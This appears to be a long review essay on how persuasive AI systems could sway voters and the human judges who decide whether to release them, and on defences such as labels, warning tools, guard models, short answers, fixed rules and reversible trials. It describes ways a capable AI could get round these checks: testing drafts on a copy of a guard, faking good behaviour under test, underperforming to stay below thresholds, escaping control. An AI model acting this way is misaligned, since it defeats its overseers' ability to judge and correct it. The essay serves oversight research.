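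The Senate had 96 members when Johnson became leader, which makes 4,560 possible pairs of trading partners. A million people make about 500 billion pairs, too many for any human broker to consider. Each person might gain from her own deal and still wish the AI were less powerful. But if she refused the deal, she would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the AI down.

This is a strong argument about what people could be induced to do. It is a weaker argument about what they could be led to believe, because offering a judge a good deal gives the judge no reason to think that an answer is correct.

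An AI might have a large effect without being much more persuasive than humans. Shifting 1 percent of ten million voters would change 100,000 votes, and George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people but still worries, because people need time to write and spread arguments, while a handful of companies can now produce them in huge numbers. Those companies could dominate what McKenna calls the marketplace of arguments, the supply that everyone else draws on when discussing public questions.

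Suppose there are ten arguments on each side of a question, and a reader sees five at random. The chance that all five favour the first side is under 2 percent. If a company adds 90 arguments for that side, the chance rises to 62 percent, even if the new arguments are no better than the old ones. The company might sincerely believe its conclusion and still be wrong. Readers would be less exposed to this if they relied on editors or institutions that looked for the best arguments on each side.

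### Why people may be hard to persuade

Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) is the best-known case against the idea that people are gullible. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, starts by arguing that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, so they must have been reasonably good at telling useful messages from harmful ones.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Mercier says that humans evolved from sceptical ancestors, rather than from gullible ones who slowly learned to resist better and better liars. Chimpanzees are extremely sceptical, and usually ignore a human who points to show them where something is. Humans came to accept far more information than other apes do, and could do so safely because they check it. Mercier calls this combination open vigilance.

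One of the checks is whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, the more a claim clashes with her beliefs, the more likely she is to reject it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* identifies good arguments and trust in the speaker as ways to overcome this resistance.

A superintelligence could earn people's trust and build convincing arguments. Mercier says that strong arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind in the laboratory, at least on logical and mathematical problems with a clear answer. So open vigilance is a good reason to doubt that bare assertion or crude propaganda will work, but a much weaker reason to expect a limit on such a persuader.

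Vigilance also depends on signals that are hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which reliably shows they are fit enough to escape because a sick gazelle can't do it. A fluent and detailed answer used to be a fairly good sign that a person knew the subject, but an AI system can give such an answer whether or not it is right. Listeners in the political experiments barely noticed which persuaders made more false claims.

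The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises a similar objection, comparing modern persuasion to junk food that exploits appetites evolved for a different environment. Mercier agrees there is a mismatch but thinks it is modest. He says that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 percent, and that people's main mistake with information is rejecting things that are true. The calorie comparison is only partly reassuring, because a small daily surplus can do a lot of harm over the years.

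People may also be less vigilant with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further towards its view. Many people thought an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The effect might be smaller on subjects people care about.

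A related argument is that evolution has trained people to persuade as well as to resist persuasion. It didn't train them to prove theorems, so it isn't surprising that machines can beat us at mathematics, but human talent for persuasion may already be near its limit. This is a reasonable argument for expecting smaller gains, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. Evolution worked on running for much longer than on speech, and a motorcycle still outruns every animal. A human persuader is also limited to one brain, one lifetime and one conversation at a time, and a superintelligence may not be.

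### Advertising, attention and rivals

Most attempts at mass persuasion achieve little. *The evolution of trust*, a review of Mercier's book in strategy+business, reports that companies spent over half a trillion dollars on advertising in 2018, and that the effects are hard to measure and probably small. Mercier thinks even notorious propaganda mostly failed to change people's minds, and that people in North Korea often go along with propaganda outwardly to stay safe.

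The weakness of advertising is weak evidence about the limits of conversation, because advertisements can't answer objections. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that AI conversations in the "Levers" study were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single written messages, depending on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

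Simon thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI makes the conversation itself almost free, but a campaign still has to pay to reach the voter.

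Rival persuaders can also cancel each other out. If two campaigns can each move a voter 10 points in opposite directions, she ends up roughly where she started, and the same is true if both become twice as persuasive. But both campaigns have to reach her and be about equally persuasive, and on many questions only one side has an interest in persuading anyone. Binder expects competition to limit what any one AI could gain, but warns that the most capable AI could use what it gains to increase its lead.

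### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from people recruited to have a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own chances to persuade.

Researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, but each person in one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

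| Measure of the change in opinion | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point agreement scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, counted as yes or no | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The hidden effect was just large enough to detect on the agreement scale, which combines three questions and is more sensitive.

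Both models could persuade people. In a separate experiment with different participants, a single conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. In ordinary use, however, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more openings, but 40 percent of the hidden-persuasion group still never encountered the subject.

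The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. After adjusting for people who never received the message, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had the fewest, but their views moved no further. The hidden arguments were also short: the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

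The comparison also favours the open conversation because people gave their opinions immediately after it, while the hidden arguments could be weeks old. The hidden effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last day, and 0.059 among those who'd had one in the last week. These groups weren't random, so this is only weak evidence that the effect faded, and even the last-day effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

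Hiding the persuasion didn't fully work either. Users in that group were slightly more likely to say the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they didn't trust it measurably less, or use it less during the study.

Persuasion was easier in some ways than it would normally be, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But the assistant had instructions to be restrained, nobody had trained it specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study, all of which made persuasion harder. A more capable system might find better opportunities to persuade people, but a company that made its chatbot try harder would make the effort easier to notice.

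### What the absence of visible effects can show

Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

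This is weak evidence about persuasive ability. An advertisement made with AI still has the limits of an advertisement, and an effect of half a point would be undetectable when polls are off by four points for other reasons.

Tadepalli's figures for text-message canvassing are more informative. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those kept talking for an hour or more. For every million voters contacted, that is 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If a fifth of those long conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain 340 to 680 votes. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone who kept talking would gain at most 3,400 votes, so the election result would be almost the same.

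Foreign influence campaigns have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on them described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because other people weren't replying. Successful covert operations would be harder to find, but that is no reason to assume they exist.

Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) also gives real-world effects more weight than experiments. Linch adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, far more slowly than software engineers have. If AI could do most of a salesperson's job better than a professional, companies would have a strong reason to use it. Adoption can lag behind ability, but adoption rates are better evidence than election results because businesses can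 measure sales directly.

The secret Reddit experiment suggests the opposite. Linch reports that the AI accounts did better than about 98 percent of the forum's users at changing minds, whereas OpenAI's contractors had rated a similar model's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The two percentiles measure different things, and the AI accounts lied about who they were. The AI also didn't have to compete for attention, because people post their views on that forum to get replies.

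Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes getting attention in the skill, and by that definition it is fair to call present systems mediocre persuaders. But if persuasion means only changing the mind of someone who is already listening, the fact that elections look normal is little reason to lower a high estimate of AI's persuasive ability.

### Effect, reach and durability

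It helps to separate how many people a persuader reaches, how many of them it persuades, and how many stay persuaded:

lasting change = share reached × share persuaded × share who stay persuaded

Suppose an AI reaches 1 percent of a population and persuades 20 percent of those it reaches, and 15 percent of those stay persuaded for a year. Out of 100,000 people, that is 30. If the AI persuaded everyone it reached, the number would rise only to 150. If it instead reached half the population and was no more persuasive than before, the number would be 1,500.

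Greater intelligence would probably make a conversation more persuasive, but perhaps not by much on familiar political questions. In the "Levers" study, tenfold increases in computing power brought small gains, and extra claims added less and less. Persuasion could increase more on questions where the listener can't check the argument. The limit on Bayesian persuasion holds only under conditions that few real listeners meet.

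A system's reach depends less on its intelligence than on who controls the popular apps and what people want to talk about. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Intelligence could increase reach indirectly, because people would have good reasons to consult a system that solved their medical, legal and financial problems, and it wouldn't have to interrupt them to get their attention.

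How long persuasion lasts is harder to predict. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation disappears within ten months. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a favourable account of social media shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. In the main experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear build-up from repeated brief arguments, so repetition may not make the effect last. A system might do better by changing who the listener talks to, so that her friends keep reminding her of the new view. It could also get her to do something irreversible before the effect wears off.

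Limited attention and the fading effects of persuasion therefore protect the public much more than they protect a judge in a laboratory. Her job requires her to listen, and if she approves the release of a dangerous system, changing her mind a month later may be too late.

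## Protecting human judges

A judge's employer can give her help while she listens, limit what reaches her, limit what she can decide, or limit the persuader. Researchers have mostly tested help for the listener, against AI models that are far from superintelligent. Support for the other protections comes more from reasoning than from data.

### Labels saying that a message comes from an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Knowing this might make people more careful, but the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found mixed evidence. In some experiments, people rated an argument as less persuasive if they thought an AI had written it, while in others it made little difference.

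People's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to how much it persuades them, so Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no detectable effect on persuasion.

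In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tried the same thing in conversation. Their 1,500 British participants chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

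The plain label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The fuller version quoted the bot's real instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. People who saw the fuller version argued back more, and their opinions shifted half as much.

This is a good reason for regulators to require companies to disclose a chatbot's aim, provided somebody can check that the disclosure is true. Velez and colleagues add that open persuasion, which worked far better than hidden persuasion in their experiment, is also easier to regulate. But an operator can disclose only the aims it knows about, and it wouldn't know about an aim that a superintelligence had developed on its own.

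### Warnings and inoculation

A general warning doesn't require anyone to know the persuader's aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning, a few sentences long, that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced how much the AI shifted people's political views by about 48 percent. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

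The warning didn't measurably reduce people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Suppose an adviser convinces a judge of 80 percent of the true claims it argues for and 60 percent of the false ones. If a warning halves both figures, to 40 and 30 percent, she accepts fewer claims of both kinds, but her being convinced is no better a sign of truth than it was before. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also weakens honest persuasion.

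Warnings seem to work badly against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. A banner warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but didn't detectably change how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to apologise. People on guard against persuasion are probably watching for someone who disagrees with them, so they may miss flattery.

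Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people practice. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People who meet a weakened form of an argument or tactic should be better at resisting the full-strength version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a YouTube campaign that showed about 5.4 million users 90-second videos on tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies.

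*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

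Nearly all of this evidence comes from posts and videos, not conversations. Trainers also can only teach people about tactics they already know. A superintelligence could invent new tactics, or use none and rely on well-chosen facts.

### Tools that point out manipulation

A tool can alert people during the conversation, as an alternative to training them beforehand. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one with an animated dog that stays on screen throughout the chat and alerts the user when a second AI model detects any of five patterns, including flattery and brand promotion. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that steered them. People followed 71.7 percent of the steered recommendations without the tool and 53.7 percent with timely alerts.

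Teaching people about the patterns beforehand made no significant difference, and neither did making them write a response to each alert. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. People also didn't learn from the alerts to spot manipulation themselves. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger effect. Its 488 participants asked for everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky choices. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the bot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked its manipulative replies, and participants could click to see the tactic and the aim it might serve. This group moved 3.3 points towards the bot's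 aim, compared with 15.3 for everyone else.

But the tags came from the manipulator itself. The researchers had the bot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and their tool displayed that choice. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. So the result shows how much a nearly perfect detector could help, but nobody has one. A hostile superintelligence wouldn't reveal its plan, but a laboratory that learned to read a model's internal activity reliably might recover part of it.

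### An AI assistant as a guard

A more flexible tool is a second AI that reads the conversation and gives the listener private advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a warden. It can't block or rewrite anything, so the listener still decides.

An experiment tested the warden on 120 people making four kinds of decision: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant see, which business strategy to present, and where to invest. Without a warden, an AI with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4 percent of the time. With a warden, that fell to 30.4 percent, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator.

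The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present. In the hiring task, for example, it flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. A warden prevents 35 bad decisions per hundred conversations with a hostile adviser and causes about 9 per hundred with an honest one. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, it helps overall when more than about one adviser in five is hostile. If being manipulated is ten times worse than being misled by a false alarm, that threshold falls to one in 40.

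Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models played the listener.

| Guard | Manipulator's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| No more capable than the listener | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

A weak guard did almost as well as a strong one, which gives some reason to hope that today's models could help protect people from much more capable ones. However, simulated listeners are unreliable stand-ins for people, and these manipulators were trying to steer the listener, not to get past the guard.

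A manipulator that did try to get past the guard might well succeed, because AI models can be persuaded too. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, every model tested got AI reviewers to switch from rejecting requests to approving them, even though the reviewers had been given written policies to apply. A manipulator with a copy of the guard could also test drafts on it until one got through. If the guard catches 99 percent of manipulative messages, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 different drafts will get past it. A laboratory can make this harder by keeping the guard secret and using several guards built in different ways.

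A guard could also check facts, which would help a listener who hears dozens of claims in fifteen minutes. If the persuader says only true things, the guard would have to work out what was left out, and that may take as much knowledge as the persuader has.

### Shorter messages, delays and more judges

A laboratory can also restrict what reaches the judge, most simply by capping length and speed. When AI persuaders had to write as briefly and slowly as human debaters, their effect fell by about 4 points. Each doubling in the number of claims seems to add about the same amount of persuasion, so each halving of the limit should remove only about that amount. A more capable persuader would use the remaining space for its best few arguments.

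A delay before the decision removes false urgency and gives the judge time to reconsider and ask other people. The persuasion may also wear off, since most of a conversation's effect on political opinions seems to fade within a month. But a delay does little if the persuader can talk to her again on the last day, or if she has the argument in writing and can reread it. It is also harmful when the urgency is real.

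Several judges are safer than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of false arguments. If their mistakes are independent, three judges who must all agree would accept one false argument in a thousand. But if 5 percent of false arguments fool everybody, a panel of any size will accept at least that 5 percent, and a persuader that could recognise those arguments would use only them.

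In *universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, who worked on the debate proposal, imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage a project. Showing the same argument to ten copies would persuade all ten. Judges with different training and values should do better than copies, but people share many weaknesses.

Keeping the judges apart stops one who has been persuaded from persuading the others, but it also stops the judges from noticing if the persuader tells them different things. A sensible compromise is for them to reach their verdicts separately and for someone else to compare the transcripts before the verdicts take effect.

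### Answers of only a few bits

The most drastic restriction is to let the judge see almost nothing. The idea comes from work on iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI. A person answers a hard question by dividing it among many AI assistants, the developer trains a faster model to imitate the team, and the process repeats with the new model as the assistant. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes high-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer can take in a lot of information at once, from low-bandwidth oversight, in which each overseer sees only a tiny piece of the problem. An argument long enough to corrupt an overseer shouldn't fit into such a small piece.

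A message of *k* bits, each a 0 or a 1, can take at most 2^*k* forms. If *k* is small, people can read every possible message in advance and discard any that seem dangerous. The table assumes that one person reads a message a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Length of message | Possible messages | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 9 years |
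| 30 bits | About 1 billion | 9,000 years |
| 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 (about 1,329 bits) | 10^400 | Never |

Twenty people could vet every 20-bit message in about five months. Nobody could do that for even a short paragraph.

The limit has to cover everything the judge receives. A hundred yes-or-no answers make a 100-bit message, which has about 10^30 possible forms. The timing of an answer can also carry information. If the system can answer after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 1,024, its choice of delay can carry 10 bits, so the laboratory should pass on answers at fixed times.

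Short answers are a strong defence against long arguments, emotional appeals and cognitive exploits, but not against lies. A superintelligence needs only one bit to answer "yes" falsely when asked "Is this system safe?", and the judge gets no reasons that she could use to test the answer. Short answers are therefore most useful when she can check them herself. For example, if a debater names one faulty step in a long computation, she only has to check that step.

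A judge who sees only one fragment of a plan also lacks context, and may approve it without realising what the whole plan would do. Nobody knows whether hard problems can generally be split into pieces this small. If they can't, a laboratory that insists on low bandwidth will have a safer system, but one that can't answer many of the questions it was built for.

### Rules fixed in advance and reversible decisions

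A judge who can be talked into anything is less dangerous if her decision doesn't depend on what the persuader says. Suppose a laboratory decides, before anyone has spoken to a new system, that it will release the system only if three outside teams have searched for dangerous behaviour and found none. If one team finds some, the laboratory doesn't release the system, however brilliantly the system argues that the test was unfair. The rule blocks stories made up to fit the results, appeals to enormous stakes, and attempts to lower the judge's standard of proof halfway through.

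A rule can still fail if the person the system is talking to also interprets it. The AI reviewers that approved bad requests had policies to follow, and a human judge could likewise decide that her case was an exception. It would be safer to let only people who have had no contact with the system change the rule, and only after a delay. A capable system could also satisfy the rule dishonestly, by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. And a fixed rule meant to exclude convincing but bad evidence will sometimes exclude good evidence that nobody foresaw.

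Reversible decisions limit the damage if a judge is wrongly persuaded, whatever method the persuader used. Instead of fully releasing a system, a judge can approve a one-month trial with a few users and a working off switch. She can then learn from what the system does as well as what it says.

However, a system that understood the arrangement could behave well until the decision became permanent. The risk of an irreversible step also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of being reversible, the chance that all ten are is about 60 percent. The judge should therefore ask what it would take to undo everything so far, not just the latest step.

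### Training models not to manipulate

The remaining protections apply to the persuader. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success or require cumbersome testing. Developers first have to define manipulation, which philosophers haven't managed to do. Training a model to be truthful can also backfire by rewarding subtler deception that its trainers fail to notice.

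Training a model to refuse certain requests is easier. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a test of this with 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions to extreme harms such as terrorism. A model is told to convince a simulated user, and another AI judges whether it tried. The test doesn't measure whether the attempt would have worked, because finding that out with real people would be unethical.

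The team tested newer models in February 2026 (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme harms. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, compared with 35 percent of the time for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also varied with how much it was set to reason before answering, from about 90 percent on the low setting to about 25 percent on the high setting.

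All of these models now have successors, but the results show that a company can train a model to refuse such requests, and that the next version may stop refusing them. Requests to argue for undermining human control of AI, another category in the test, matter more for judges. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused those only 15 to 20 percent of the time. The test also measures only whether a model complies when a person asks it to persuade. A model that refused every such request might still argue for goals of its own.

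### Company thresholds and the law

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents set out how a company will manage risks as its models improve, often by naming a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework, which a model reaches if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks that April, leaving it to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour.

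A threshold's usefulness depends on how accurately persuasion can be measured. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average. The test had too few participants to tell whether that was chance. A model could also deliberately persuade less well during testing to stay below a threshold.

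The strictest legal limit is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

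These conditions keep ordinary advertising legal, but they leave gaps. A chatbot that slightly influenced a million voters might not significantly harm any one of them, and Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. It is also unclear whether a misleading selection of true facts counts as a deceptive technique.

The Act's most important gap for judges is its exemption for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A laboratory employee deciding whether to trust a new system would often be working in that period. The Act also relies on fining companies. Fines give a company a reason not to build a manipulative product, but they can't deter a system already trying to escape the company's control.

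### What each protection addresses

The table also includes debate and machine-checked proofs, the main protections against arguments that are too long to check.

| Protection | Means of persuasion it addresses | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Posing as a human | Anything an AI can say openly |
| Disclosure of the persuader's aim | Hidden aims and one-sided evidence | Aims that the operator doesn't know about |
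| Warning or inoculation | One-sided claims and familiar tactics | Flattery and new tactics |
| Manipulation alerts | Flattery, emotional pressure and false authority | Selective use of true facts |
| AI guard | Hidden steering and false claims | Messages the persuader has tested on a copy of the guard |
| Caps on length and speed | Large numbers of claims | A few very good arguments |
| Delay | False urgency and passing emotion | Repeated contact and lasting effects |
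| Separate judges | Personal profiling, attachment, and threats or bribes aimed at one person | Arguments that fool everyone |
| Answers of a few bits | Long arguments, emotional appeals and cognitive exploits | Simple lies |
| Debate | Omitted evidence and faulty reasoning | Errors that neither debater can locate |
| Machine-checked proof | Long or intricate deductions | False premises and disputed values |
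| Rules fixed in advance | Convenient explanations, enormous stakes and shifting standards | Good behaviour put on for the tests |
| Reversible decisions | All of them, by limiting the damage | A system that waits |
| Training not to manipulate | Manipulation on request | Subtler deception that training has rewarded |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Manipulative or deceptive products that cause significant harm | Systems still in development, and small harms to many people |
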